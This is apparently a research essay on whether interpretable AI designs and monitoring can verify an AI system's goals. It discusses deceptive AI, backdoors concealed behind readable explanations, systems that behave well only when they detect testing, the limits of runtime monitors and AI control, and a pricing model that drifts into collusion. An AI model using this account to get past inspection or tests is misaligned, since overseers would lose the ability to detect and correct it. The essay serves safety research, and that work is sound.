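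Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: information, meaning what the state correlates with, and use, meaning what the state leads the system to do. Under a classic principle based on use, a system wants p if it acts in ways that would bring p about if its beliefs were true. The alarm relies only on information. Testing use would help distinguish the two readings of "deception". If the variable records scams the assistant has detected, raising it should make the assistant flag honest emails. If it represents an aim to deceive, raising it should make the assistant's own messages misleading, whatever their topic.

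Amplifying a feature can change a model's output without showing that the feature represents a goal. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge obsessively, but this does not show that it wanted anything. A feature named "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal.

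He reviews existing methods and finds little that applies to goals. Probes, small classifiers trained to detect a proposition in a model's activations, need training cases where the right answer is known, and nobody has independent information about a model's goals to train them on. Sparse autoencoders list concepts without anyone naming them first, but published work gives no clear sign that they also capture attitudes. Some models write out their reasoning in whole sentences before they answer, and this text can state goals, but it is often inaccurate and leaves a lot out.

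The concept layer that Madsen and colleagues built into Steerling-8B has the same limitation as the sparse autoencoders. It logs concepts by design, and its library includes eight related to AI alignment. When one of these is active, the log doesn't show whether the model aims for what the concept describes, expects it or is only discussing it.

### When two sets of goals fit the same system

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a problem that goes back to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system equally well. If so, a thought log would partly reflect the interpreter's choices.

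Suppose a chess program can either force a draw or launch an attack that will win or lose the game, and it chooses the draw. It might value a draw at 0.5 of a win and give the attack a 40% chance of winning, so the draw scores 0.5 against the attack's 0.4. Or it might value a draw at 0.9 of a win and give the attack an 80% chance, so the draw scores 0.9 against 0.8. The move is the same in both cases, but in the second case the program has a much weaker preference for winning over drawing.

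If the program has a readable variable for its chance of winning, an inspector can tell which description is right, which is an advantage over only watching it play. The abstract argues that the ambiguity can remain even when interpreters take a system's internal organisation into account. But inspectors concerned with safety only need every reasonable interpretation to rule out the dangerous aim. That is a weaker requirement than a unique log, and it may be achievable for small systems.

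### Whether the readable parts contain the aim

Designers can put an explicit aim into a system, which is the best support for the premise that its readable parts include whatever determines its aims. For example, a chess program could have a search that anyone can follow but a scoring network that nobody can. The program lists its possible moves and the opponent's replies, and the network scores each resulting position from 0 to 1. The program then plays the move that guarantees the highest score, whatever the opponent replies. If a queen move guarantees 0.62 and a rook move 0.55, it plays the queen move. The score is an explicitly represented target that drives the program's moves. If researchers replaced every score s with 1 − s, the program would steer towards the positions it used to avoid.

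The program's goal still depends on which positions the network scores highly. If the network learned from games against weak players, it may give high scores to positions that contain a trap, because weak players fall into traps. Against similar opponents, aiming for traps looks the same as aiming to win, and only games against a strong opponent would show the difference. A thought log that recorded the goal as "I win this game" would be wrong, because it would be using the designers' name for the score. Reading the search therefore replaces the question of what the program's goal is with the question of what the network scores highly, which may be no easier to answer.

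An AI agent that combines readable planning code with a language model would have the same structure. An inspector could follow every step of the plan, but not how the model judged that plan to be the best one. A designer could try to make that judgement readable by passing it through named variables such as "benefit to the user" and "risk of harm", as a concept bottleneck does with a diagnosis. But training those variables would require labelled examples of a model's goals, and the variables could still carry more information than their names suggest.

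### What the unread part could do

In the discussion below *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a commenter asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure that it contained no deception. According to another comment, if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. By one reply's estimate, explanations so far account for 20% to 50%, at best, of the small parts of models they address. According to another reply, the exact values of readable variables could carry hidden information, as they do in concept bottlenecks. Guide Labs tried a mild version of running only the understood part when it removed the residual channel from a smaller model, and accuracy fell.

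A proven upper limit on the unread part's influence would be more useful than an average percentage. Suppose an agent chooses the action with the highest score, and its readable variables give "ask for permission" 3.0 and "go ahead" 1.0. If the unread part can change any score by at most 0.5, the scores can get no closer than 2.5 and 1.5, so the agent will still ask. If it can change a score by 1.5, the scores could become 1.5 and 2.5, and the agent might go ahead. Steerling-8B's average concept contribution of 88% gives no such limit for any particular choice. The limit would also have to cover the layers that compute the readable variables, because these layers could set "ask for permission" to any value.

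A small gap in what can be read matters more when a system acts many times. If the unread part has a 1% chance of determining each action, independently of the others, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of determining at least one action in a 200-step task.

A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that narrowing the question doesn't remove this problem. To answer even one question about a system with certainty, such as whether it is deceiving its users, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system invalidates the answer. The commenter therefore considers full human understanding unattainable. This argument applies only to certainty, however, and an inspector may accept less.

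### New situations and further training

Someone who knows why a system behaves well can often predict when it will stop doing so. Gao argues this in the same post, and compares it to fixing software with a debugger, which shows what the program does at each step, instead of changing settings until the fault disappears. His team's bracket-counting circuit is a small example, since reading it led to correct predictions of failures on untested inputs.

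Even a complete reading of a network doesn't show everything that will happen when it acts. For example, a pricing model might have a single input, the ratio of a rival shop's price to its own, and a single learned curve. It raises its price by 1% if the ratio is 1 or more, and otherwise lowers its price to match the rival's. An inspector can see the whole model in one plot, and it looks like a cautious rule for staying competitive.

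The model's price alternates between $10.00 and $10.10 against a rival that always charges $10. If the rival installs the same model and both start at $10, the ratio between their prices stays at 1 and both prices rise by 1% every week. After a year they charge $16.78, as though they had agreed to overcharge their customers. No variable in the model stands for high prices. The increase comes from the curve and the rival together, and an inspector would discover it only by thinking to simulate two copies. In such a case, the inspector lacks knowledge about the world the system acts in.

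Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that any explanation short enough for people to grasp has to leave out the long tail of unusual cases, where the risks often lie. Someone may also have created an unusual case deliberately, as a backdoor. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, and the attack on PIP-Net showed that an attacker can train a readable model so that its explanations conceal a backdoor.

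Further training can also invalidate a reading. The measured separation between Steerling-8B's named and unnamed concepts got worse when the developers trained it to follow instructions. Any guarantee about a system's goals would have to include a way to recheck it after each round of training.

### Reading fast enough

At 50 tokens a second, a model like Steerling-8B would produce up to 8,000 concept values every second. A person reading one value per second would need up to 333 days to read an hour's output, so software would have to read it instead. People would then need a reason to trust the software, and the experiments on human understanding suggest that a clear display can make people less likely to notice a mistake.

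Software can check a system's actions as it takes them, which is called runtime monitoring. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on formally verifying the plans of agents based on language models, and finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only the next step or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. The pricing model is an extreme case, since each 1% rise looks harmless.

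### A checklist for the design families

To verify an AI system's goals, a readable design would have to provide variables that represent those goals, proof that these variables drive the system's actions, a limit on what the unread part of the network can do, and evidence that covers rare situations. The table gives each family of designs a grade based on the results in the earlier sections.

| Design family | Variables for aims | Proof that they drive action | Limit on the unread part | Rare situations |
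|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive networks | None | Exact, but only for a score | Nothing is unread | Curves continue where there is no data |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | None | Exact, but only for an output | Nothing is unread in small ones; deep ones have unnamed sums | Formulas can fail outside the data |
| Prototype networks | None | Exact for the last layer | No limit | Tiny pixel changes moved the matches |
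| Concept bottlenecks | Possible if people can label aims | Exact for the last layer | No limit, because concepts leak | Correcting a concept can make answers worse |
| Attention, text-selecting and self-explaining networks | None | Partial | No limit | Explanations can hide a deciding input |
| Rule-learning networks | Possible as explicit rules | Complete where rules provably match | Symbols can have the wrong meaning | Proofs cover every set of facts |
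| Transformers with separable parts | None found | Good for a few tiny circuits | No limit | Correct predictions from one circuit |
| Language models with a concept layer | Topics, with a few alignment concepts | Exact for the next token's score | Size on display, but no upper limit | No evidence |

No family of designs meets all four criteria. The additive and rule-learning networks do best because people can check them completely, but the question of goals hardly arises in most of their tasks. A pneumonia model that adds up 46 curves has no goals of its own, and doctors need to know whether its risk score is right. The question matters most for systems that plan and act over many steps. The last two designs in the table are the most likely to be part of such a system, but they also leave the most unread.

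The rule-learning networks show how a design could meet this standard. A rule such as "if the action needs permission and nobody has given it, ask" could make an aim explicit, and a proof that the rules match the network would hold for every possible set of facts. Someone would still have to check that the symbol for "needs permission" is true of the actions that do need permission and false of the rest.

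### Readable models and guaranteed safety

Rudin argues for readable models in decisions such as bail and medical treatment, and doesn't discuss the goals of autonomous systems. Her argument could be extended to require that people use only systems they can read completely. This would work wherever models like her three-rule arrest predictor are good enough, because they are too simple to contain a hidden goal. But Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language, and any fairly general autonomous system would need both.

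Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteeing a system's behavior, which might make it unnecessary to know its goals. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

They argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. Months of evaluation preceded the release of ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Such a run is therefore weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest when they say that a car with no interventions in a million miles probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. Ruling out that rate with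 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, and the result holds only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. Tests are also poor at exposing a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

The guaranteed-safe approach addresses the pricing example, because an adequate world model would include the rival shop, but it moves the difficulty to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that bear on safety, and admit that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal rules usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong. A proof based on a mistranslated rule gives false assurance, just as a misnamed concept does in a bottleneck. No approach in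 that review is sound, complete, scalable and correct about meaning while also preserving the agent's usefulness.

### Sparse models for a narrow purpose

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model with their method. They suggest instead training a weight-sparse model, linked by bridges to an existing dense model, only on a narrow set of texts that matters for safety, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could be a valuable tool for safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe enough to deploy.

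This is the most practical suggestion for using a readable design on the largest models, because it avoids most of the extra computation. But whoever chooses the texts has to know in advance what deception by the model looks like. A collection of texts about other people's lies would produce circuits for recognising deception, the same problem as with the email assistant. The dense model might also pursue its aims by different means on texts outside the collection, and the bridges may be inaccurate. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the research "a very ambitious bet" and presents it as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

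### Doubts about high reliability

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more intelligent than people. Nanda, who once believed that interpretability could, suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He now thinks people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but forget to apply it to interpretability, which must deal with superposition and errors in its own tools. He also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of any complex system in unpredictable situations.

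His argument is mainly about tools for existing models. He says it is hard to predict what would be possible if developers changed how they train language models, and readable designs are such a change. An architecture that guarantees a variable drives the output removes one source of error. His general doubt about complex systems still applies, because no architecture guarantees that the variable is labeled correctly or that the system is in a familiar situation.

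In an article published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend assuming that efforts to explain models through their smallest parts will fail. They compare AI models with the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which would mean compressing the model at least a billion times. If such compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much simpler.

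They also point to the record of past methods. Researchers at DeepMind needed months to find the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying and altering patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack.

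The methods on their list all explain models after training, so those failures count only indirectly against readable designs. The argument about size applies to both approaches, but only to an explanation of everything a model does. A thermostat's aim can be stated as one number, and a larger system's aim might be stated in a sentence. The evidence that nothing else in the system overrides that aim is the part that would be long.

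### Combining partial reading with behavioural tests

Nanda and others conclude that safety should rest on several imperfect checks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that the team can test on safety-related tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes and says that people could be "pretty confident" that an AI system isn't sabotaging them if they get the early stages right. He is referring to systems that precede superintelligence.

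The value of a second check depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous systems and partial reading also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of dangerous systems. If the misses always occur together, both checks miss 10%, so the reading adds nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues also assume independence when they calculate the reliability of redundant parts. A readable design could help here because its evidence comes from the system's computation rather than its answers. But a system that recognises a test may have different activations as well as different answers, so the two checks could fail together.

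*Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes combining evidence from inside models with behavioural evidence, and says it is unclear whether current methods of looking inside work well enough on the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. It lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

Some researchers prefer safeguards that don't depend on identifying a system's goals. According to one comment on Nanda's post, researchers using this approach, known as AI control, usually assume that a system may have bad aims and hidden reasoning, and they rely on limits to what it can do. A readable design would help with such safeguards but isn't required for them.

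To measure how often reading and behavioural testing miss the same systems, developers could train hidden aims into test models and count how many escape both checks. The results might be too optimistic because, according to another comment, companies train their products' outputs much harder to seem friendly than researchers train the outputs of such test models. Behavioural tests may therefore work less well on real products, and reading may matter more there than the experiment would suggest.
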